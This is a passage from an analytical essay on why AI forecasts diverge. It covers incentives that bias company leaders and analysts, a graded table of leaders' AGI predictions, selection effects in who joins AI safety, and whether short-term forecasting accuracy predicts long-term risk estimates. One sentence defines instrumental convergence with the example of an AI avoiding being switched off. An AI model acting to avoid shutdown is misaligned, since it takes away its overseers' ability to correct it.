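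*Conflict or Credibility* defends the analysts, arguing that their praise credibly signalled good inside information that companies could not publish directly without legal risk. If so, the recommended shares should have done well afterwards, but in Michaely and Womack's data they did not.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed the careers of about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. The most accurate analysts were 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less for analysts' careers, and optimism mattered more, when they covered shares that their own firm had sold. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000.

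Forecasts can become too optimistic even if nobody lies. If firms promote optimists, sincere optimists reach the best-known firms, and the public hears more from them. Pessimists who want to be promoted also have a reason to make their forecasts more optimistic. A boom in AI could plausibly have the same effects.

### Economists who want attention

Publicity gives forecasters a different incentive, which is to stand out. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled economists who all have the same information but gain from being the one who got it right. In an earlier version, Laster and colleagues wrote a forecaster's pay roughly as

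base pay − s × (error)² + b × (share of the publicity)

Here s is the weight the employer puts on accuracy, and b is the weight it puts on publicity. Everyone who made the correct forecast shares the publicity equally.

Suppose that 50 forecasters all privately give an event a 10% chance, and that they care only about publicity, which is split equally among those who turn out to be right. If all of them predict that the event won't happen, each has a 90% chance of getting one-fiftieth of the publicity, an average share of 1.8%. Someone who switches to predicting that it will happen has a 10% chance of getting all of it, an average share of 10%. Others will follow until five predict the event and 45 don't, when either prediction gives an average share of 2%. Five forecasters then publicly predict something that they think is 90% likely not to happen, and the public sees disagreement among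 experts who privately agree.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who need publicity most, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for economists at industrial corporations. Independent forecasters also had the largest errors, and the average forecast was more accurate than 37 of the 38 forecasters with long enough records. This evidence is indirect, since unusual methods might also explain why independent forecasters differed more. No industry leaned consistently towards high or low growth, so wanting attention seems to have made forecasts more extreme but not more optimistic. In AI, predictions that AGI will arrive next year and predictions that the bubble is about to burst both attract attention.

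### The certainty trough

People can also be overconfident because of where they stand in relation to a technology. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied nuclear missile guidance systems. The people who produced the knowledge about the missiles' accuracy knew how uncertain it was. People who were committed to the missiles but only used that knowledge were more certain. People who distrusted the programme, or backed a rival weapon, were very uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

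The METR time horizon fits the pattern. Enthusiasts extend its curve into the future, while Cotra, whose employer produces it, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The plausible range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR has few very long tasks. Investors seem likely to be in the trough, as do company leaders who no longer do research. If so, some of their confidence comes from not seeing the messy data, and they would be just as confident in an anonymous survey.

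However, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that climate modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify their models' shortcomings. She had observed and interviewed modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. AI researchers who have spent years on one method could likewise be less able than others to see its faults.

### How did company leaders' forecasts turn out?

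AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records prominent predictions about AI and grades them when they fall due. By September 2026 it had graded five of eleven. The three by company leaders were all wrong. So was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, which led him to say hospitals should stop training them. The only correct prediction was about the Olympiad gold medal, on which the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against a more sceptical colleague.

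The table includes other dated forecasts by Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The wording comes from the Ledger, Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) and *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* and Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*.

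| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, May 2024 | AGI: "Next year" | Missed |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030, with a probability of about 100% | Open |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | Missed, though the first half is arguable |
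| Altman, January 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Missed, but many companies got there later |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI replacing "most software engineers' work" within six to twelve months | Open until January 2027 |
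| Hassabis, January 2025 | Google DeepMind close to solving a Millennium Prize problem within 12 to 18 months | Missed; OpenAI solved one after 20 months |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five | Open |

Every forecast whose date has passed was too early, but some were much closer than others. Amodei's forecast of 90% AI-written code was wrong worldwide in September 2025, and Intelligibberish complains that the claim was then quietly narrowed to code at Anthropic. But in 2026 Narayanan wrote that many companies and teams had basically reached 100%. He added that this had not made software engineers obsolete, and that companies were releasing software only moderately faster. Amodei was therefore about a year early on what AI could do, while people who expected an upheaval to follow were further off.

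Altman's forecast about agents is hard to grade because he used the word "may" and didn't define a material change. The AI 2027 scenario made a similar prediction for 2025, that many companies would find ways to fit agents into their work. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls that broadly accurate. Musk's two missed forecasts are easier to grade. According to Intelligibberish, he has predicted AGI within the next year for several years in a row, and his latest deadline is the end of 2026.

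The open forecast about software engineers looks doubtful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined the length of task that AI completes with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the length measured in real work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as the length measured inside Google.

### Were the leaders only slightly too optimistic?

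Todd concludes that company leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little". He thinks someone who assumed that whatever leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

The two forecasts in the table that came true late fit the rule. Hassabis's 18 months became 20. Tripling Amodei's six months gives 18, or September 2026, which is about right if one counts the companies Narayanan had in mind. But the other forecasts can't yet disprove the rule. Tripling the time Musk allowed for AI more intelligent than any human, for example, moves his deadline from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. The average delay also looks short because it can include only things that have already happened, which leaves out anything that takes twenty years. Todd's verdict is fair for the last 18 months, though more so for Amodei and Hassabis than for Musk.

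A small error on a six-month forecast also becomes a large one on a longer forecast. Under the same rule, Amodei's "2026 or 2027" could mean as late as 2033, and Altman's forecast for AGI could mean as late as 2037. Both dates are still well before the median LEAP expert's date of 2050.

Hassabis's longest forecast was also more cautious than those of the other three. Google's profits can pay for much of his company's work, while the others have had to raise money from outside investors. We would expect this pattern if fundraising encouraged early dates, but four people are far too few to show that it does.

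People with a stake in AI have sometimes forecast its progress more accurately than their critics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted how far AI would get in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, called the forecast "pure fantasy", but Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Most of the numbers in Todd's own 2025 article on AGI turned out too low or about right, though many readers had accused it of repeating company hype. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly argues that nobody can dismiss the belief in imminent superintelligence as the talk of charlatans, because many well-informed people with good forecasting records take it seriously.

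### How much to discount an interested forecast

A listener should ask how much more likely the statement is if it is true than if it is false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that some breakthrough is near. A company leader would announce that it is near with probability 0.8 if it is, and with probability 0.6 if it isn't. After hearing the announcement, your probability should be

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%

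Now suppose that a source with nothing to gain would say so with probability 0.7 if the breakthrough is near and 0.1 if it isn't. After hearing it from this source, you should believe

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 64%

If a breakthrough is real, the leader is more likely than the disinterested source to announce it. The announcement is weak evidence only because the leader would often make it even without a breakthrough. It is still evidence, so it would be a mistake to go below 20% because the leader is selling something. Someone who predicts AGI "next year" every year is almost certain to make that forecast whether or not it is true, so it should leave you at 20%, even in the year it comes true.

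Silence from the leader is more informative. The leader stays silent with probability 0.2 if the breakthrough is near and 0.4 if it isn't, so your probability should fall by 9 points to 0.04 / 0.36, or about 11%. The announcement raises it by 5 points. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, derived a similar result for investors listening to an analyst who may be biased, and found it in a large set of earnings forecasts. Investors react more to bad news than to good, and the difference grows with their suspicion of the analyst.

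By the same reasoning, statements against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Narayanan expects slow change, so his statement that many companies have reached nearly 100% AI-written code is more convincing than the same statement from Amodei. OpenAI's figures showing that its AI's real tasks are short deserve more weight than a sceptic's estimate would.

The same announcement from several leaders is weaker evidence than it seems, because they want the same investors and read much of the same research. If five leaders made the announcement independently, your probability would rise from 20% to about 51%. Since they aren't independent, it should probably be closer to 25%.

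### What helps

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets listeners discount a forecast, but they may not discount it enough. Investors could find out which bank had sold a company's shares. Michaely and Womack found that prices rose by 2.7% when that bank's analysts recommended the shares, compared with 4.4% when other analysts did. Investors had evidently noticed the conflict, yet they still paid more for shares that then did worse than the market.

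Private or anonymous forecasts remove the reward for saying something one doesn't believe. If leaders gave an independent organisation confidential probabilities on the questions they discuss in interviews, the difference between their private and public forecasts would show how much of their public optimism was insincere. Confidentiality would not correct sincere beliefs that years of fundraising had encouraged. Anonymity also protects careless forecasters, so it would be better to keep the forecasts sealed and publish them with names once the answers are known.

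Scoring past forecasts reveals errors whatever their cause, so it helps counter sincere bias and biased promotion as well as lies. It requires rules written in advance and a fair sample of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger states how it will grade each prediction, but it deliberately collects the loudest ones, so its hit rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate the leaders' ordinary forecasts are. Grok, which is made by Musk's own company, is one of the AI models that check its verdicts. The AI Futures Project grades its own forecasts, but it does report errors. For example, it expected the leading AI company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now estimates the lead at zero to two months.

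Newspapers that write only about the person who came closest this year encourage forecasters to gamble with their forecasts, as large prizes do. Publishing everyone's average score over several years would encourage this less.

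## Do people's views decide whether they enter AI research or AI safety?

Money and careers can change what people say about AI, but groups can also disagree because different people join them. Someone who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to work on preventing one, while someone who finds the idea silly will probably do something else. A difference between groups that comes from who joins or answers, rather than from what members learned, is called a selection effect.

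Take 100 graduates who have never studied the question. Twenty of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the other 80 put it at 1%, so their mean is 4.8%. If five of the worried graduates and one of the others go into AI safety, the mean in that field is

(5 × 20% + 1 × 1%) / 6 ≈ 16.8%

People in the field are, on average, three and a half times as worried as the class they came from, though nobody has learned anything. The median, which surveys often report, rises even more, from 1% to 20%.

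Selection has less effect on a field that takes in more people. If 15 of the worried graduates and 30 of the others joined, the mean would be 7.3%. The few people who worked on general AI around 2010 were therefore probably more strongly selected than people in today's AI industry, many of whom join for the salary or because the work is interesting.

### Optimists, leavers and superforecasters

People who expect fast progress in AI seem more likely to become AI researchers, as AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* points out. This can bias a field even if the people it recruits from are right on average. Suppose students' guesses about when human-level AI will arrive follow a bell curve around the true date, with a standard deviation of 15 years. If only the quarter with the earliest dates become AI researchers, their guesses will average about 19 years too early. AI Impacts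 adds that this applies only to forecasts based on personal judgement. Optimists and pessimists who extend a published trend by the same fixed rule will get the same answer.

Some people turn down jobs at AI companies because they think the work is dangerous, and others resign for the same reason. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers with the same views as the graduates. If ten of the 20 worried researchers resign, along with four of the other 80, the company's mean falls from 4.8% to 3.2%. A resignation can change the mix of views in both AI research and AI safety if the person then goes into safety work, as Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* did after leaving OpenAI.

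A field's average risk estimate can also rise because people leave, even if its members studied the question honestly. Suppose ten people join AI safety thinking that the risk is 10%. After two years of study, five think it is 2% and five think it is 18%, so the mean is still 10%. If four of the people at 2% then leave for other work, the mean among the remaining six rises to 15.3%.

Superforecasters were identified by their accuracy on short-range geopolitical questions, where the right answer is usually that little will change. As the invented example of a bold and a cautious group showed, cautious forecasters do better when most questions are about rare events, but worse when most are about benchmarks that AI usually passes. A geopolitical tournament would therefore tend to select cautious forecasters, who would do worse than bolder ones on AI benchmarks unless they changed their habits.

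This might partly explain why superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to all four AI results in the 2022 tournament. It probably doesn't explain why they forecast geopolitics so well, because anyone can learn to say "no" more often, and volunteers trained in probability still scored much worse. Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's importance faster than experts have since 2025, so their caution doesn't seem to be a fixed habit.

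Forecasters selected in other ways may have different views. One commenter in the online discussion *tetlock on low ai xrisk* said they knew many excellent forecasters, such as the group Samotsvety, who thought AI much more dangerous than the superforecasters did. But forecasters who choose to work on AI questions are also a selected group. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* raises this concern about Metaculus, whose AGI forecasts seem to come from people unusually interested in AI.

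### Did groups that joined for different reasons forecast differently?

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public predictions made since 2000 and collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation. For each prediction, AI Impacts estimated the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. The median was 2033 for researchers working on general AI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else.

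This is the order we would expect if optimists chose to work on general AI. But the four medians come from only 13, 16, 6 and 6 statements, made over at least 12 years. Everyone in the collection had also chosen to make a prediction in public. AI Impacts concluded that experts' dates were probably too early, perhaps by decades, but acknowledged that it was hard to rule out expertise as the reason for the differences.

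For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the long-run effects would be if that happened.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
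| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| People at conferences on AGI | 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The two groups that chose to attend conferences on big questions about AI thought catastrophe was two to four times as likely as the two groups of more typical AI researchers did. A lack of technical knowledge can't explain this, because nearly everyone in the AGI group did technical work. The philosophy group was often critical of claims that AI would progress easily, but was still fairly worried about catastrophe.

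Attendees of the AGI conferences were a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who answered. The overall median year is therefore the same as theirs, although the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. If every group had replied at the same rate, and each group's average answer had stayed the same, the overall average estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have been about 12% instead of 18%.

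Müller and Bostrom also describe two earlier polls that show how much the choice of conference matters. In 2006, 123 people answered a poll at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of AI research, which many prominent researchers attended. Fifty of them thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought machines never would. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave 2045 as the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The questions differ, but so few people at the 2006 meeting expected human-level AI soon that this expectation can hardly have drawn most AI researchers to the field.

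### Who answers surveys?

People who think a survey's topic is misguided may not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether the survey was missing others like him, they picked 28 people at random who had not replied and pressed them to answer. Only three did. Two of the three were among the most-cited authors, and both expected human-level machines earlier than that group's median, so Müller and Bostrom found no sign that the missing people expected them later. But the other 25 still hadn't answered, and the firmest sceptics were probably among them.

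Müller and Bostrom's medians leave out sceptics who replied but ticked "never" instead of giving a year. This hardly affects the date for a 50% chance, because only seven people ticked "never" for it. For a 90% chance, 28 of the 170 did, so the published median of 2075 is too early to represent everyone who replied.

In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger said that about 500 people applied to the 2022 tournament and that research assistants judged which of them counted as experts. Karger called the result a convenience sample and accepted the criticism that its experts were more closely tied to effective altruism, and perhaps younger, than people would expect. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, which Karger thought was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the final forecasts.

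Comparing the tournament's effective altruists with its other experts can show how much they affected the group's average, but not why they hold their views. The movement attracts people who already worry about AI, and it also introduces its members to reasons for worrying.

Karger prefers the approach in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, where Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues started from a list of published researchers. With such a list, organisers can check whether, say, senior people or those from certain countries replied less often. They can't do the same for researchers' views on AI, because nobody has a list of what those views were before the invitation arrived.

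Selection doesn't always change the answer. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers will be capable of subjective experience, and warned that their sample probably had too many people who find the topic important. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2050. A larger, more representative survey of AI researchers, which they cite, also found a median of 2050. The definitions weren't quite the same, but shifting the first group's date by twenty years to correct for selection would probably have made it a worse summary of what researchers think. Weighting LEAP's experts to correct for who took part hardly changed the results either.

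### Or do people become worried by studying AI?

Safety specialists may think AI is dangerous because they have spent years studying how it could go wrong. AI researchers may expect fast progress because they know how fast it has been. If so, the groups' views differ because of what they know, and correcting for selection would discard that knowledge.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. But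 among people who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read that research, which would also produce a correlation between knowing it and being worried.

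A handful of safety researchers could also have produced most of this correlation. Field's percentages and averages imply that there were only seven or eight of them, and most came from a single fellowship, which also funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.6 for agreement that the risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. Experts' ratings of their own knowledge of instrumental convergence had a standard deviation of 1.3. If the safety researchers rated theirs two points higher than the others did, their presence alone would create a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if knowing the term made no difference among the other hundred or so experts. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether knowing the term made a difference among the rest.

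Safety researchers in the survey agreed most that existing methods can produce AGI (3.6), while academics (2.4) and industry professionals (2.3) were about equally doubtful. These results don't support the idea that optimists about current methods go into industry, but only about 14 respondents worked in industry.

### What would settle it?

The best evidence would be views recorded before people chose a career. Researchers could ask first-year computer science students about AI and follow them for ten years. If the students who later joined AI safety were already much more worried than their classmates, selection would explain at least part of the gap. If the two groups' views diverged only after they joined, study or the influence of colleagues would be the better explanation. I know of no study that has done this for AI. LEAP may provide a small version of this test, because some of its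 experts will change jobs while on the panel.

People who switch fields offer similar evidence if someone recorded their views on several dates. A researcher who became worried about AI in 2023 and moved to a safety organisation in 2024 didn't get the worry from their new colleagues. They may well have got it from studying AI, in which case they would be an example of both learning and selection. Explanations people give years later for moving are weaker evidence, because people tend to remember their careers as more logical than they were.

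Researchers have run small experiments that randomly assign people to read the arguments, which removes the problem of who chooses to read them. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not enough to show that the texts had an effect. At most 87 people finished this part, or about 22 per text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for five minutes of reading.

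AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of Americans who each read one argument that AI is risky. Afterwards, 20% raised their estimate of the risk, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. In an earlier round with 40 people, counterarguments appeared below each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. As a control, some people in the poll read that AI might contribute a lot to music production. They found this about as compelling as the real arguments, so many of the changes were probably noise.

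Longer exposure to the arguments hasn't changed many minds either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side's views changed much over four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, even though participants could earn money for persuading others.

These results make it a little less likely that arguments alone turn ordinary researchers into worried ones. But reading an essay is different from working on a problem for five years, and many of the tournament's participants had probably heard the main arguments before. An AI safety fellowship with 100 suitable applicants for 50 places could run a better test by choosing between them by lottery and surveying all 100 two years later. Since both halves had wanted to join, any average difference between them would come from the fellowship. It still wouldn't be clear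 whether the fellows had learned facts or just absorbed their colleagues' opinions.

People's views probably affect which field they enter, and what they study there probably affects their views, but neither makes people agree. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

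### Should we ignore a group that selected itself?

Even if selection explains why safety specialists are so worried, the sceptics' estimate isn't necessarily the right replacement for theirs. In the example of the graduates, correcting for selection lowers the estimate from the safety field's mean of 16.8% to the whole class's mean of 4.8%, which is still well above the sceptics' 1%. The 94 graduates who did something else are a selected group too. Their mean is only 4.0% because some of the most worried graduates went into AI safety. People who make a career of criticising AI safety are probably selected much more strongly than those 94.

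Even 4.8% is only the average guess of people who haven't studied the question. Selection can explain why a group's average is high or low, but it can't show that any of the group's arguments is wrong. An engineer who suspects that a bridge is unsafe is more likely to volunteer to inspect it, but if the engineer reports a crack, it still makes sense to check for the crack. It makes equal sense to check a sceptic's report that a supposedly dangerous AI system failed in ordinary use.

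Selection matters more when a group gives only a number, without its reasons. If 90% of safety specialists say that the risk is serious, this is weak evidence, because most people who thought otherwise would never have joined the field. It would be more informative if many of them changed their minds in the same direction after a new experiment, because how they entered the field doesn't explain why so many would change their minds at once.

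A selected group's optimism can also turn out to be justified. The 21 people surveyed at the 2009 AGI conference were surely more optimistic about AI than most researchers, yet they gave machines only a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030. By 2023, language models were already solving most of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark. Correcting the 2009 group's exam forecast for optimism would therefore have made it less accurate. The general-AI researchers' median date of 2033 for human-level AI may still prove too early, as AI Impacts expected.

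## Does short-term accuracy show who is right about the long term?

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. According to Hadshar, 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered this question, which counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. The experts put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%.

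Waiting until 2100 won't settle this disagreement. If AI has wiped out humanity, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it hasn't, the result will favor the superforecasters, who gave it a 99.62% chance, over the experts, who gave it 97%, by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1. Old long-range forecasts on other subjects don't help much either. Open Philanthropy notes that they are often too vague to grade, or depend on figures that nobody reliably collects any more. People therefore look at short-term records, hoping that the forecasters who were more accurate about 2024 will also be more accurate about 2100.

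### Were the accurate forecasters more worried or less?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

These results do not rule out a real correlation. With all 169 participants, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.078 (from 1/√(n − 3)). Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.15. The true correlation would have to be about 0.22 or larger for a sample of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

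Even a correlation of 0.15 can mean a large difference in risk estimates, because the estimates vary so much. Suppose a typical participant's estimate is ten times higher or lower than the median. With a correlation of −0.15, the least accurate quarter of participants would give estimates about 2.4 times as high as the most accurate quarter's. Luck can also make a relation look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in scores was luck, a correlation of −0.21 between risk estimates and real skill would appear as −0.15, and the least skilled quarter's estimates would be about 3.5 times as high as the most skilled quarter's. The experts' estimate of extinction risk is eight times the superforecasters', so the test could have missed a relation that matters, in either direction.

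The result also depends on how those 38 questions happened to turn out. If language models had stopped improving in 2023, the people who expected little from AI would have scored better, and accuracy might have correlated with low estimates of AI risk.

The test was also weak because worried and unworried people made similar short-term forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI were extreme only in their long-range forecasts. Two people who give the same probabilities for 2024 get the same score, whatever they think about 2100. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views once they no longer risked an embarrassing score. That may be so, but someone who fears the AI systems of 2070 has no particular reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024.

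A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed even more about AI risk, by about 25 percentage points. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. Based on how participants said they would change their minds, the answer to the best question would narrow the gap by only about one point.

### Other short-term evidence

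One tournament result seems to favour low estimates. For dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict each other's forecasts, and those who did this best were less worried. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts at 0.24%. Both figures are far below their groups' medians.

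This is weak evidence about AI, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters predicted other superforecasters' answers better than the experts did, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may already know each other's views. Karger and colleagues add that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, but someone can misjudge other people's views and still be right about AI.

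There is some evidence that people who are better at predicting other people's forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions. If this were also true of long-range questions, it would be a reason to trust the lower estimates, but nobody can check this yet.

Epoch AI compared respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The first group generally forecast higher benchmark scores. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

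Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that very advanced AI is decades away. He and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* disagree mainly about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards such AI, rather than how fast the scores will rise, so one more year of benchmark results can't show which of them is right.

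Other forecasters besides Samotsvety have excellent short-term records and worry more about AI than the typical superforecaster does. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), a reader named the Metaculus community and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Like Samotsvety, both had done well in a yearly contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that people with high risk estimates, the reader included, were more likely to notice it. Still, these examples show that either side can cite forecasters with good records.

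### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

A better test would use long-range forecasts that have already resolved. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored a rare set of them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change and which regions would break away. He chose these subjects because they change slowly and have known causes, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of getting them right.

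Participants counted as experts on nuclear weapons if they had spent a good part of their career on the subject or had written about it. Four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 qualified. Nine participants in 1997 counted as experts on borders.

| | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score | Experts' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | Non-experts' forecasts above 50% that were wrong |
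|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 23% | 45% |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | 24% | 27% |

The nuclear experts were more accurate than the non-experts by 0.40 standard deviations. They also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less, so their advantage didn't come just from raising more alarms. For forecasts about borders, the small difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

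Tetlock and colleagues think differences in the underlying science are a more plausible explanation than the hurried conditions, since the border experts had to hurry no more than the nuclear experts, who spent about a minute on each country. Scientists know exactly what a country needs to build a bomb, but nobody has comparable rules for when a region will secede. Nuclear experts may also have needed to ask only a few questions, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it feared for its existence, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

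Those were the only three countries that changed status, so luck could have played a large part. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts' lead holds up under several definitions of which countries were hard to predict, including one that counts only these three. But regrouping the other countries does not increase the number of status changes on which the forecasts were tested.

AI risk resembles both subjects. Only a few organisations can afford the chips, electricity and engineers needed to build a very capable AI system, much as with nuclear weapons. Predicting whether such a system would turn against people, and whether governments would stop it, seems at least as hard as predicting a secession. The study also can't show whether either group is good with very small probabilities. Participants could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Forecasts of 3%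 and 0.38% would both have been rounded to zero.

Extinction caused by AI has never happened, so Tetlock's 1997 question about nuclear war may be a closer comparison. The nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years and an 11% chance within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one in either period, so the experts scored better. But the experts gave 29% for 50 years and 40% for 100 years, while the others gave 30% and 42%. Trusting the experts more because of their record would therefore barely change the long-range forecast.

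The experts' good record also depended on no nuclear war breaking out before 2007. If one had, their Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a sudden disaster will discredit the best forecasters whenever they took the danger less seriously than other people did. This applies to superforecasters on AI, who take its dangers less seriously than others do.

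### The superforecasters' case

Superforecasters can point to their tested calibration and to how rarely comparable things have happened. No technology has come close to wiping out humanity, and earlier forecasts of advanced AI have a poor record. Some teams in the tournament also argued that an AI system would gain little from hunting down the millions of people in remote places. Someone who puts the risk at 3% should be able to explain why AI would be so different from earlier technologies.

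But the questions behind that calibration were short-range, and few concerned probabilities as low as 0.38%, which take many questions to check. It would take about 100 independent questions about events that a forecaster calls nearly impossible, with none of the events happening, to be fairly sure that such events happen less than 3% of the time. At a rate of 3%, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 100 happened.

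People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which they answer. In a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had settled views. That seems right, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the gap between the superforecasters and the experts.

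### The experts' case

The experts anticipated more of the recent progress in AI than the superforecasters did. They can also argue that past technologies are a poor guide to one that could make plans and act on them. If they are right, the superforecasters' usual starting point is of little use for forecasting AI.

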